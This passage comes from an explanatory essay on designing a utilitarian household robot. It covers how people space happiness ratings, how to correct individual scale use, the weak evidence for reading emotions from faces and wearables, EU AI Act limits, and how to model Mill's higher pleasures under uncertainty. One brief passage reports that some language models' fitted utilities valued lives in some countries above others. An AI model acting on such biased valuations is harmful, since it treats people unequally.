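Those who replied mostly accept the mathematics but dispute how unevenly people space their ratings in practice. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used surveys that followed people over time in three countries. They compared ratings of jobs, partners and neighbourhoods with what they call "get-me-out-of-here actions", such as quitting or divorcing. The lower the rating, the more likely people were to leave, and the relationship was close to a straight line. For example, Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships* reports that people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had a 10% probability of quitting.

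Even spacing would produce a straight line if each extra unit of dissatisfaction added equally to the chance of leaving. It might not, since someone who can't afford to move out may stay in a marriage they rate at 2.

Plant argues that people who want to be understood have a reason to use the scale as a listener would expect, and that the obvious way is to space the numbers evenly. Anyone who rejects even spacing needs another account of how people answer, and Plant notes that a researcher with such an account could use it to correct the numbers. After reviewing the evidence, Plant thinks the worst plausible revisions would be modest. Women might turn out to be happier than men, and some countries would move in the international rankings. Random differences between people matter even less in a large sample, because they cancel out, but a household robot can't rely on this when it has only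 two people to measure.

The most direct measurements come from *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025), which surveyed 1,268 people in the United Kingdom and estimated the spacing between the numbers on a life satisfaction scale in four ways. The researchers asked half the group to treat the scale as linear and compared the two halves' answers. They had people rate their own height from "extremely short" to "extremely tall" and later give it in feet and inches, and did the same with weight. Finally, people who had not seen the linear instruction moved sliders to show how far apart they took the numbers to be.

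Kaiser and Lepinteur score how uneven a scale's steps are, from 0 for even steps to 1 for a scale on which a single step contains all the difference. Their four estimates ranged from 0.105 to 0.151, which is mild. In the slider task, 42% of people indicated that they spaced the numbers evenly. But the methods gave different results for which steps are large, so a designer can't simply apply a correction.

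On the same measure, squaring a scale from 0 to 10 scores 0.19, which is more distortion than any of the four methods found. Much less distortion can reverse the choice between (5, 5) and (3, 6.5) if it falls in the wrong part of the scale. If the two steps between 3 and 5 are each 15% smaller than average, the step from 5 to 6 is 16% larger and the step from 6 to 7 is 9% larger, the two options have equal totals, and this distortion scores only 0.03. When a robot chooses between close options, the difference between their totals will often be smaller than the scale's error.

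In a 2026 revision, Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 25% of the results could change direction if people space the points on the scale as unevenly as they plausibly do, and about 60% could if any spacing is possible. So researchers usually know whether something raises or lowers happiness, but they know much less about how much it matters compared with other things. For instance, small changes in spacing substantially changed the amount of income that would make up for unemployment. A utilitarian robot needs this kind of comparison whenever it helps one person at another's expense.

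As a possible remedy, Liu and Netzer proposed in 2023 that researchers record how long people take to answer questions about their happiness, since people tend to answer faster when their feeling is far from the border between two answers. A robot could time its users' answers without asking them anything extra.

Uneven spacing between the points on a happiness scale is easy to confuse with a wish to help the worst off. Layard and Oparina asked 2,068 people in the United Kingdom how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. They set the value of going from 2 to 3 at 100, and the median answer for going from 9 to 10 was 49. The answers roughly fit a rule that adds the square roots of people's scores. Under this rule, two people who both score 5 have a total of 4.47, and two people who score 3 and 6.5 have a total of 4.28, so the equal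 outcome ranks higher.

Layard and Oparina treat the square roots as a moral weighting of scores that already measure happiness evenly. But a respondent who thinks the step from 2 to 3 feels bigger than the step from 9 to 10 could give the same answers. The question was also hard, and the 21% of people who said it made no sense to them at all showed no extra concern for the unhappy in their answers. If the lower steps really are bigger, a robot meant to follow Mill should correct for that. If they are not, taking square roots gives an unhappy person's gain extra weight that it does not have in Mill's "sum total of happiness".

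### Two people and one thermostat

The nurse and her father disagree about the heating. The robot can set the living room to 18°C or 22°C for the evening, and it has asked both to rate evenings at each temperature from 0 to 10. Over the past few months, the father has kept all his ratings between 4 and 6, while the nurse has used the whole scale.

A common way to put such answers on the same footing is to *normalise* them, so that each person's lowest answer becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1:

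normalised rating = (rating − lowest rating) ÷ (highest rating − lowest rating)

| | 18°C | 22°C |
|---|---|---|
| Father's rating | 4 | 6 |
| Nurse's rating | 8 | 3 |
| Sum of ratings | 12 | 9 |
| Father, normalised | 0 | 1 |
| Nurse, normalised | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sum of normalised ratings | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The robot would choose 18°C from the raw ratings and 22°C from the normalised ones. Which is right depends on why the father's ratings stay between 4 and 6. He may be a reserved man who understates strong feelings, and then normalising recovers what he feels. But if he is even-tempered, normalising makes his mild liking for warmth count as the strongest feeling in the flat.

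Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, object to a similar correction because it mixes up how people use a scale with how they feel. They separate the two by asking calibration questions, such as how dark a circle is, which have the same true answer for everyone. They use the answers to estimate each person's *shifter*, which measures whether they tend to give high or low numbers, and *stretcher*, which measures how much of the scale they use.

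The best thermostat setting depends on how widely each person spreads their ratings, but a constant error doesn't affect it. If the father always answers two points too low, the totals for both temperatures fall by two. Turning the heating up from 18°C to 22°C raises his rating by 2 and lowers the nurse's by 5, so 22°C is better only if one of his points is worth more than 2.5 of hers. Suppose they both rate the same set of circles from 0 to 100, and her ratings cover a range of 60 points while his cover 15. One of his points is then worth about four of hers, and the robot should turn the heating up. If his ratings of the circles range as widely as hers, the robot should leave it at 18°C.

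Ratings of circles can't fully correct ratings of comfort. In a sample of 3,358 online workers, Benjamin and colleagues found that general habits explained only about three fifths of the differences in how people use scales, and the rest depended on the subject of the question. With few calibration questions, corrections for a single person are also biased and noisy, so Benjamin and colleagues correct statistics for whole samples. A robot has to correct individuals, but it can spread its questions over months. When people retook the survey, typically seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in the stretcher persisted, compared with about half for the shifter. This helps the robot, which mostly needs the stretcher. The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) reports high praise from reviewers for the method, but the questions are costly and still need testing beyond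 American online workers.

Some people answer only with focal values, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this. If the father were one of them, a slightly warmer room would either leave his answer at 5 or move it all the way to 10, and no stretcher could correct that.

A robot that watches what people do instead of asking them faces the same problem. It can infer a reward function that explains someone's choices, but Daswani and Leike note that multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which choices are best. The father's inferred rewards could therefore be in any unit, and adding them to the nurse's would be like adding pounds to yen.

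A multiplier that stretches someone's happiness scores is partly a claim about how much that person feels, and such claims have a bad history. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, describes how Edgeworth assigned individuals different capacities for pleasure according to their place in an evolutionary order. Without good calibration data, a designer should probably count everyone's points equally, although this favours people who are more willing to give scores of 0 or 10.

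### Asking, watching and guessing

Asking people is the most direct way to get the numbers. In *experience sampling*, a phone or beeper prompts people during the day to record how they feel. A robot could do the same aloud or on a screen, with a slider and a reminder to treat all its steps as equal. Kahneman and colleagues cite several studies in which rating an experience as it happened had little or no effect on how people later judged it, but those episodes were short. Few people would want to rate their mood all day, some will inflate their ratings to be polite to the robot, and the nurse can't give a rating while she is asleep.

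A human observer is a useful benchmark for any sensor. An observer estimated the discomfort of 53 of the colonoscopy patients every minute during the procedure. The average of the highest and last estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings, and the physicians' overall ratings correlated with their patients' at 0.67. A correlation of 0.7 means one set of numbers accounts for about half the variation in the other. The observer and physicians were in the room and watching a procedure that often hurts, so judging happiness from a camera on a kitchen shelf is harder.

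**Faces.** *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, examines the evidence that faces reveal emotions. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But on average they scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. The review found that an emotion does not reliably produce the same expression, that an expression does not indicate one specific emotion, and that results from one culture or situation often fail to carry over to another. Software that correctly detects a scowl may therefore be wrong to infer anger.

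Later tests have mostly supported this caution. Damien Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial programs on 937 videos in 2020. Depending on the program, they identified which of six emotions was intended 48% to 62% of the time, and they did worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition from its face analysis service, partly because experts do not agree on what "emotion" means. However, Alan Cowen and colleagues used software in 2021 to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that similar expressions tend to occur in similar situations around the world. This suggests that faces carry information about the situations people are in, but it does not show that software can measure how happy a particular person is.

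Programs that identify emotions from a person's voice do well on actors and much less well on ordinary speech. In a 2024 competition that used clips from podcasts, the winning program picked the right one of eight emotions in a little over a third of cases, compared with an eighth for guessing. Listeners had judged which emotion was right for each clip, and nobody had asked the speakers how they felt.

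**Wearables.** In a 2018 laboratory study by Philip Schmidt and colleagues, body sensors distinguished stress from other states with up to 93% accuracy, but only 15 people took part and the experimenters induced the stress. Björn Siepe and colleagues (2025) had nearly 800 students wear a smartwatch for three months and report their feelings several times a day. For most of them, the watch's stress score had almost no relationship with the stress they reported. Heart rate also rises when people climb stairs or hear good news, so a fast pulse alone doesn't show that someone is stressed.

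**Language models.** A language model can estimate someone's mood from what they write or say. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2024) found that GPT models' ratings of emotion and similar qualities in short texts had correlations of 0.59 to 0.77 with human readers' ratings. These correlations measure agreement with readers, who may misjudge the writer. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) compared indicators drawn from online text with survey answers in 30 countries. Each source gave a coherent picture of wellbeing, but the two agreed only modestly about which countries were doing better. Online text shows how readily people express wellbeing, not how many people have it.

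Language models can also guess how satisfied a person is from facts about their life. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this against survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models picked up broad patterns, such as the effects of health and income, but did worst in countries that their training data covered poorly. A household robot could reasonably use a language model to learn that people hate being woken after a night shift, but it would still have to find out how much a particular nurse minds.

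### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act restricts some of these instruments. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face, voice or heartbeat. Since February 2025 it has banned these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In other settings the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, and operators generally have to tell people about it. The Act's preamble justifies these restrictions by citing the same weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues had identified.

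A robot in a care home might be allowed to read the residents' faces under the high-risk rules, but not the staff's, because the home is their workplace. This applies even though the same camera records both groups. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly and does not let employers use it for general monitoring of stress. A utilitarian robot would therefore have more information about the residents' happiness than about the carers', and could easily end up neglecting the carers.

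The Act leaves some ways around this. It does not count pain or tiredness as emotions, so a robot may look for signs that a carer has hurt her back. The guidelines exclude the analysis of written text from the definition, because text is not biometric data. The robot can also ask the carers how they are.

### Carrying the error into the choice

A robot should treat a reading as evidence about happiness and not as happiness itself. If the errors are random, the standard method is to move the reading part of the way back towards what is usual:

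best estimate = usual value + *k* × (reading − usual value)

*k* = variance of true happiness ÷ (variance of true happiness + variance of the error)

For readings of this kind, *k* is the square of the correlation between the readings and the truth. Suppose being woken usually lowers a person's happiness by 4 units, and a camera reading indicates a drop of 12 for the nurse. If the camera were as good as the colonoscopy observers, with a correlation of about 0.7, *k* would be about 0.5 and the best estimate would be a drop of 8. With a correlation of 0.3, *k* would be 0.09 and the estimate would be 4.7. A reading from a poor sensor should therefore move the estimate only slightly from the usual value. The robot could get that usual value from surveys, a language model or, best of all, the nurse's own past answers.

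Once the robot has its best estimate, the remaining uncertainty does not affect which action has the highest expected happiness. An estimate of 8 adds the same amount to the sum whether it could be off by 1 or by 6. The uncertainty does matter when the robot could find out more before acting.

In the thermostat example, suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that one of the father's points is worth one of the nurse's and a 40% chance that it is worth four. On average, one of his points is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 of hers. This is below the 2.5 needed to justify turning up the heating, so the robot should keep the room at 18°C. But if it first asked them both to rate some circles and learned the true ratio, it would turn up the heating in 40% of cases, gaining 2 × 4 − 5 = 3 of the nurse's points each time. The answers are therefore worth an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 of her points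 each evening the robot has to make this choice. The robot should ask unless the annoyance of being questioned outweighs this benefit.

This calculation can give opposite answers depending on whose points the designer uses as the unit. Suppose the chances are the other way round, with a 60% chance that each of the father's points is worth four of the nurse's and a 40% chance that their scales match. His average point is then worth 2.8 of hers, so his gain of 2 is worth 5.6 of her points. This is more than her loss of 5, so the robot should choose 22°C. If the designer counts in the father's points instead, the nurse's loss is 5 points if their scales match and 1.25 if they don't, which averages 2.75. This is more than his gain of 2, so the robot should choose 18°C. The results differ, despite the same evidence, because each calculation treats a different person's points as fixed. The designer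 has to choose a unit before averaging, and the scale of the person whose answers are better understood is probably the safer choice.

More readings reduce random error but not bias. If a stroke has left one side of the father's face slack, a camera may register sadness every day, and a year of readings would only make the robot more confident in its mistake. The robot can compare the camera's readings with what he says when he is willing to answer, and learn a correction for him alone. If he can no longer answer, the robot should give the camera's readings very little weight and ask his daughter.

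## Representing higher and lower pleasures

Adding up feeling over time gives an hour of listening to Schubert and an hour of eating pudding the same value if they feel equally good. Mill thought this was a mistake, because people judge almost everything else by quality as well as quantity. He ranked the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings above those of "mere sensation". Earlier utilitarians also preferred mental pleasures to bodily ones, but mostly because mental pleasures are safer, cheaper and longer lasting, advantages a robot could count using Bentham's dimensions. Mill accepted those arguments and added that the higher pleasures are better in themselves. A robot that follows Mill needs to know which pleasures are higher and how much better they are.

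### The competent judges

To compare two pleasures, such as string quartets and puddings, Mill proposed asking people who are acquainted with both and equally able to enjoy both. They say which they prefer, setting aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If all or almost all of them choose the quartet, it is the more desirable pleasure. If they differ, the majority's verdict is final.

In his next sentence, Mill described a harder test. A pleasure is superior in quality if the judges prefer it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up "for any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of".

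Interpreters disagree about whether a pleasure has to pass the harder test to count as higher. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, reports that several think judges only have to prefer it to an equal amount of the other pleasure. Beaumont thinks Mill required the harder test, partly because Mill wrote in his diary in 1854 that "less of a higher kind is preferable to more of a lower". But this remark doesn't establish the harder test, since someone can prefer one quartet to three puddings without preferring it to three thousand.

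Mill relied on people who had experienced both pleasures to judge which was higher, and he defended this by pointing out that nobody else can settle questions of quantity either. For example, only someone who has had both a toothache and a burn can say which hurts more. A designer can therefore use the same survey to compare pleasures by quality and by quantity.

### Three value functions

Suppose the robot can estimate how much higher pleasure (H) and lower pleasure (L) each action will produce, measuring both by intensity and duration. The main readings of Mill then give three ways to rank the results:

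```
strict priority:  compare H; compare L only if H is equal
finite weight:    score = w × H + L, with w greater than 1
capacities:       score = exercise of higher capacities
```

In *Millian Qualitative Superiorities and Utilitarianism, Part II*, Riley (2009) argues that higher pleasures have strict priority, so that even a bit of a higher pleasure is worth more than any finite amount of a lower one. In *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, Riley (2024) finds more than two levels in Mill, with bodily sensations lowest, then ordinary mental pleasures, then the feeling of security that people get from living under just laws. A robot would need a separate number for each level.

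Riley's evidence includes a passage in Mill's *System of Logic* about natural kinds, which differ from each other in an endless series of properties. This is weak support for a claim about value, because horses differ from oak trees in endless ways, but those differences don't make a horse infinitely more valuable.

Riley's reading of Mill would also change how the robot combines people's happiness. In *Mill's Extraordinary Utilitarian Moral Theory*, Riley (2008) holds that Mill counted equal amounts of pleasure equally only when they are of the same kind. The 2024 article adds that general happiness increases only if someone gains and nobody loses. Under that rule, the robot could never increase general happiness by moving the thermostat, because either the nurse or her father would lose.

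A designer could give higher pleasures a finite weight, so that enough of a lower pleasure can outweigh them. Saunders (2011), in *Reinterpreting the Form of Qualitative Hedonism Advanced by J.S. Mill*, sees no reason to assume that competent judges always put higher pleasures first. Saunders also denies that quality is any multiple of quantity, so the weight is the designer's approximation, not a definition of what Mill meant. But a robot that sometimes gives up one pleasure for another has an implicit exchange rate, even if its designer never specified one.

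Mill's wording fits a large weight on higher pleasures fairly well. He wrote that superior quality makes quantity "of small account", which implies that quantity still counts. He also conceded that people in extreme unhappiness would exchange their lot for almost any other, which is hard to reconcile with giving higher pleasures strict priority.

**Capacities.** In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Brink argues that Mill's higher pleasures are activities, not feelings. Mill listed music, virtue and health among pleasures, and explained that judges who know both kinds of pleasure prefer the higher ones out of a "sense of dignity". On Brink's reading, happiness consists in exercising the capacities that make someone a responsible person, such as reasoning and deciding how to live. The judges' preference is evidence of these activities' value, not the source of it.

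A robot built on this reading would do less for people. If it chose the father's books and planned his days, he might feel just as content, but his score would fall because he would exercise less judgement. The formula also gives the robot no direct reason to relieve pain, so a designer would have to add one to respect Mill's definition of happiness.

### Why strict priority needs more than one number

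Programs usually store the value of an outcome as a single number. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that a single number cannot represent a strict priority of higher pleasures over lower ones if both vary continuously.

Suppose a function *u* gave every pair (H, L) of higher and lower pleasure a real number, with better pairs getting larger numbers. For any fixed H, one unit of lower pleasure is better than none, so there is a gap between *u*(H, 0) and *u*(H, 1). The gaps for different values of H never overlap, because any increase in H outranks any amount of lower pleasure. Each gap contains a fraction, since there is a fraction between any two different real numbers, so each value of H would have a fraction of its own. But H is measured on a continuous scale, which has more points than there are fractions, so no such function exists.

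If higher pleasure comes only in whole units, one number is enough to rank outcomes that are certain. For H units of higher pleasure and L units of lower pleasure, the formula H + L ÷ (1 + L) works because lower pleasure always adds less than 1 to the score. A computer stores only finitely many values, so a programmer could always find some formula of this kind. However, the formula fails when the robot averages over probabilities. A one-in-a-thousand chance of one unit of higher pleasure has an expected score of 0.001, while a certain unit of lower pleasure scores 0.5, so the robot would choose the lower pleasure.

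To keep strict priority under uncertainty, the robot has to store values as lists of numbers and compare the lists entry by entry, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that expected utility theory without its continuity axiom represents preferences with such lists. The axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who gives Schubert strict priority over pudding rejects the axiom, because they prefer any chance of Schubert, however small, to a certain pudding.

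In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) extended Hausner's result to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. They found that the best policies for ordered lists of rewards keep many of the convenient properties of policies for a single reward, which the common alternative of maximising one quantity while keeping another within a limit does not. Strict priority is therefore quite practical to program, but its results are hard to accept.

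### One chance in a thousand

The father has lost a book of poems. The robot can spend the afternoon making his favourite pudding, which is certain to give him 40 units of lower pleasure. Or it can search the boxes in the cellar, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the book and giving him 5 units of higher pleasure.

| Action | Expected H | Expected L |
|---|---|---|
| Search the cellar | 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 | 0 |
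| Make the pudding | 0 | 40 |

Under strict priority the robot searches, because 0.005 is more than 0. It would still search if the pudding were worth 40 million units. Almost anything a robot does slightly changes the chance that somebody will read a poem, so exact ties in H would be rare and the second column would rarely affect the robot's choice. The robot would make puddings only to make the father more likely to read.

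Pain makes this problem worse, because if the designer classes pain as a lower feeling, the robot will leave the father with a broken hip while it looks for the book. The designer would at least have to put severe pain in the first column.

Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, distinguishes two problems with giving higher pleasures absolute priority over lower ones. If the designer gives higher pleasure infinite value in a single sum, a 1% chance and a 20% chance of it have the same infinite expected value, so the robot can't choose between them. Ordered lists, which compare higher pleasure first, solve this problem because 0.20 is greater than 0.01. The harder problem is that they still rank a tiny chance of higher pleasure above any guaranteed lower pleasure, such as eating pudding.

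As one remedy, Smith considers having the robot ignore very small probabilities. If it disregards any outcome with less than a 1 in 500 chance, it will make the pudding. But suppose there are ten lost books, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up. If finding each book is a separate outcome, the robot ignores all ten. If "finding a book" is one outcome, its chance is about 1 in 100, and the robot goes to the cellar. The robot's choice therefore depends on how the programmer happened to divide up the outcomes. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that would be abnormal instead of merely improbable, which seems even harder to program.

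A designer could instead keep the order but add some tolerance. The robot would set aside any action whose expected H falls more than, say, 0.01 below the best available, and choose the remaining action with the most L. It would then make the pudding. Unfortunately, tolerance can make its choices go round in circles. Take three actions with these expected values:

| Action | Expected H | Expected L |
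|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 |
| B | 0.008 | 10 |
| C | 0.015 | 0 |

The robot chooses A over B and B over C, but it chooses C over A because A is 0.015 behind C.

In *Totalism Without Repugnance*, Nebel avoids such circles by leaving some options unranked. A large enough gain in the important goods outweighs any loss of trivial ones. A smaller gain can outweigh only a proportionately small loss, and if the loss is larger, neither option is better. The cellar and the pudding would probably be unranked, so the robot could do either. Nebel admits that this seems too permissive when the chance of an important gain is tiny. The programmer must also decide what the robot does when options are unranked.

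Finite weights handle the example most easily. With a weight of 20, searching scores 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 and the pudding scores 40, so the robot cooks. If the robot knew where the book was, fetching it would score 20 × 5 = 100, so the robot would fetch it. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the book, the robot searches only if the weight is above 8,000.

Mill's harder test would require a much larger weight. A man who got 40 units of pleasure from pudding every day for 80 years would accumulate about 1.17 million units. The weight would have to exceed 1.17 million for a single unit of higher pleasure to outrank that total, and the robot would be back in the cellar. No weight both passes the harder test and produces a sensible decision about the book.

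Beaumont suggests that the harder test may apply only to whole ways of living, or "modes of existence", since Mill's main examples compare lives such as being Socrates or being a fool. A person who can enjoy both books and dessert could then trade one for the other in the ordinary way. This would answer an objection that seems to refute Mill, which is that most people would rather have plenty of dessert and slightly fewer books than many books and no dessert.

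A robot could copy this by using a modest weight for daily choices and a very large penalty for anything that destroys a person's ability to read, follow music or think for themselves. Mill called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" that dies from lack of use, so the robot would need to notice if a year of puddings had replaced the father's reading. The large penalty would again make the robot sensitive to small risks, but that is much easier to accept here, because a pudding isn't worth a 1 in 1,000 risk of brain damage.

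### Learning the values from comparisons

A designer can treat the judges' test as a way to collect data. Each judge sees pairs of pleasures and picks the better one. The usual tool for turning such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each option a score *s* and assumes that:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

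If two pleasures have equal scores, a judge is equally likely to prefer either. If one scores 1 higher, the judge has about a 73% chance of preferring it. Suppose 100 judges compare a string quartet, a card game and a pudding. A computer finds the scores that make their answers most likely. Only the differences between scores matter, so we can set the pudding's score to 0. The best-fitting scores are then 0.37 for the card game and 1.43 for the quartet.

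| Pair | Judges who chose the first | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Quartet or card game | 75 of 100 | 74% |
| Card game or pudding | 60 of 100 | 59% |
| Quartet or pudding | 80 of 100 | 81% |

The fitted values differ slightly from the votes because the model has only two score differences with which to fit three results. The best fit always reproduces each option's total votes, so the totals can be used as a check. The quartet won 75 + 80 = 155 votes, and the model predicts 74 + 81 = 155.

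These scores measure how reliably judges prefer one thing to another, and a designer could easily mistake them for amounts of pleasure. If all 100 judges chose the quartet over both alternatives, the fit would keep improving as the quartet's score rose, so its estimated lead would be infinite even if every judge preferred it only slightly. Programmers normally prevent this by penalising large scores, but then the size of the lead depends on the penalty.

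To estimate a weight, the designer has to vary the quantities. Suppose that, of 100 judges, 80 prefer a quartet to one pudding, 70 prefer it to five, 50 to twenty and 45 to a hundred. The judges are evenly split at twenty puddings, so a quartet is worth about twenty. If a quartet and a pudding contain the same amount of pleasure, the weight is 20. The 45 who still prefer the quartet to a hundred puddings may believe in strict priority, or they may find that many puddings unappealing. Strict priority means preferring the quartet to any quantity of pudding, and a survey can test only some quantities, so this method can't prove that strict priority is right.

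*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes an early attempt to learn a utility function in this way. The utilitarian part of its ETHICS dataset contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. A language model learns to give each scenario a number, and is tested on whether it gives the more pleasant scenario in each pair the higher number. The best model at the time ranked roughly four in five ordinary pairs correctly, and roughly two in three pairs from a harder set.

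The task followed Bentham more than Mill, since people ranked scenarios by pleasantness alone. They also worked from written descriptions, and imagining a pleasure is a poor basis for judging it compared with having experienced it.

In 2022 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did similar work with videos, collecting judgements of which clips were more pleasant. In 2025 another team led by Mazeika asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to their answers. The larger models' choices fitted a single utility function more closely, but some models' choices implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others. A designer who replaced human judges with such a model could therefore violate Mill's rule that everybody counts for one.

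Developers widely use pairwise comparisons to train chatbots. People choose the better of two answers, and the developers fit a reward function to their choices. These raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful and harmless. The developers don't need to establish that the raters have experienced two pleasures, and they don't ask them to set aside what they think they ought to prefer.

### Can the judges be trusted?

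Mill's test would be circular if a judge had to prefer poetry to count as competent. Mill came close to this circularity when he doubted that anyone "equally susceptible" to both kinds of pleasure had ever calmly preferred the lower. But his stated qualifications are experience of both and habits of self-observation, which a designer can check without knowing which pleasure the judge prefers. For example, a judge might have to recognise a returning theme in a quartet and have enjoyed both quartets and puddings in the past year. The designer should fix these requirements before seeing any votes.

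Whole modes of existence are harder to judge. Mill wrote that Socrates knows both sides of the question while the fool knows only one, but Socrates has never lived as a fool or a pig, so he can't compare those lives with his own from experience.

A panel of concert-goers may also mistake the taste of their class or country for a fact about pleasure. Mill's defence was that people often have lower tastes because their work and company give them no chance to exercise their higher faculties. He saw no reason why everyone in a civilised country shouldn't have enough education to enjoy higher pleasures. This explains why some people never become judges, but not why educated people from different cultures disagree. A single set of scores can hide such disagreement. If half the judges prefer A to B nine times out of ten and the other half prefer B to A just as often, the model gives A and B the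 same score.

Mill gives a better reply in *On Liberty*, where he wrote that a sensible person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode". Riley takes this to mean that people may make choices about their own lives that are not the best for them. A robot could use the judges' scores as a starting guess about what the father will enjoy, and defer to him when he asks for cards instead of Schubert.

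Habit could distort the judges' preferences in either direction. Mill thought that people who settle into lower pleasures have usually lost the ability to enjoy higher ones, so they no longer qualify as judges. He attributed other lapses to weakness, as when people damage their health despite knowing that health is the greater good. A robot should therefore infer little about someone's values from seeing them eat pudding at midnight, and should ask them about it the next day, when the temptation has passed.

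Mill said less about people who prefer Schubert out of habit or pride. He allowed that pride might explain their choice but preferred to call it a sense of dignity. A designer can at least ask judges what they would choose if their choice were secret. This should reduce the influence of wanting to impress others, but not the influence of having been told all their lives that such music is superior.

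The most serious philosophical objection is that Mill gave up hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports two versions. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, argued that a hedonist can call one pleasure better than another only if it is more pleasant, which is a matter of quantity. T. H. Green argued that if dignity explains the judges' preference, they must value the activity for something other than the pleasure it gives.

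Riley answers Sidgwick by saying that any amount of a higher pleasure is a greater pleasure than any amount of a lower one, so the judges never choose the less pleasant option. To explain this, Riley uses Mill's idea of "mental chemistry". When the seven colours of the spectrum are spun before the eye, we see white, and simple feelings may similarly combine into a new kind of pleasure. Mill called this a hypothesis, and even if he was right, a new kind of pleasure need not be a greater one. Nicholas Sturgeon suggests more modestly that quality is a factor in how great a pleasure is, alongside intensity and duration, which is compatible with a finite weight. Brink accepts Green's point and concludes that Mill's view of happiness was never purely hedonistic.

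The dispute affects which sensors the robot needs. If Riley or Sturgeon is right, it should find out how the father feels while he reads. If Brink is right, it should find out whether he is really reading and thinking, even when he doesn't enjoy it much.

Mill wrote that accepting the higher pleasures is "by no means an indispensable condition" of accepting the utilitarian standard, because noble characters make other people happier even if they gain nothing themselves. A designer who distrusts every estimate of the weight on higher pleasures can therefore set it to 1 and still have a utilitarian robot by Mill's account.

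## Computing the action that produces most happiness

Once a designer has decided what to measure and how to weigh it, the robot still has to use the numbers to choose an action. Programmers have worked on this step since the early 2000s. The simplest program adds up figures that a person types in. More ambitious designs gather their own figures, simulate what will happen or learn from experience.

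### Jeremy

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy, presumably after Jeremy Bentham. It only gives advice and does not control a machine. For each action, the user names the people affected and estimates how pleasant the effect on each person will be, on five levels from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and how likely it is, on three levels. Jeremy converts the levels of pleasure into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results for each action and displays the action with the highest total. If several actions tie, it displays them all.

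Bentham also counted how long a pleasure lasts, so the full formula has three factors:

net pleasure of an action = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), added over everyone it affects

Jeremy's input screen leaves out duration, which can change the answer. Suppose the nurse's father wants to hear his opera records while she is resting and a neighbour is at home downstairs. The robot can play them through the speakers or through headphones that he finds uncomfortable. He would listen to the speakers for three hours but take the headphones off after one. The noise from the speakers might bother the nurse and the neighbour for an hour each.

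| Person | Speakers | Headphones | Speakers, with hours | Headphones, with hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Nurse | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 | −1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Neighbour | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 | −1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Jeremy recommends the headphones, and the full formula recommends the speakers by a wide margin.

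The levels are also very coarse. If the true chance of bothering each of the others is 35%, the user will probably still choose "somewhat likely", which Jeremy treats as 50%. Given the true figure, Jeremy would choose the speakers even without counting the hours. Rare disasters are distorted even more, because the lowest likelihood is 0.2 and the worst outcome is −2. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a broken hip and a 1 in 5 chance of a revolting dinner both score −0.4.

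Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version would be stricter and more impartial than a person and would consider every possible action. Jeremy considers only the actions that someone types in, so it can't suggest headphones to a user who hasn't thought of them. Its impartiality is also limited, because a user who dislikes the neighbour can enter a zero for them. The Andersons later preferred several duties, mainly because they worried about individual rights.

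### The Utilibot

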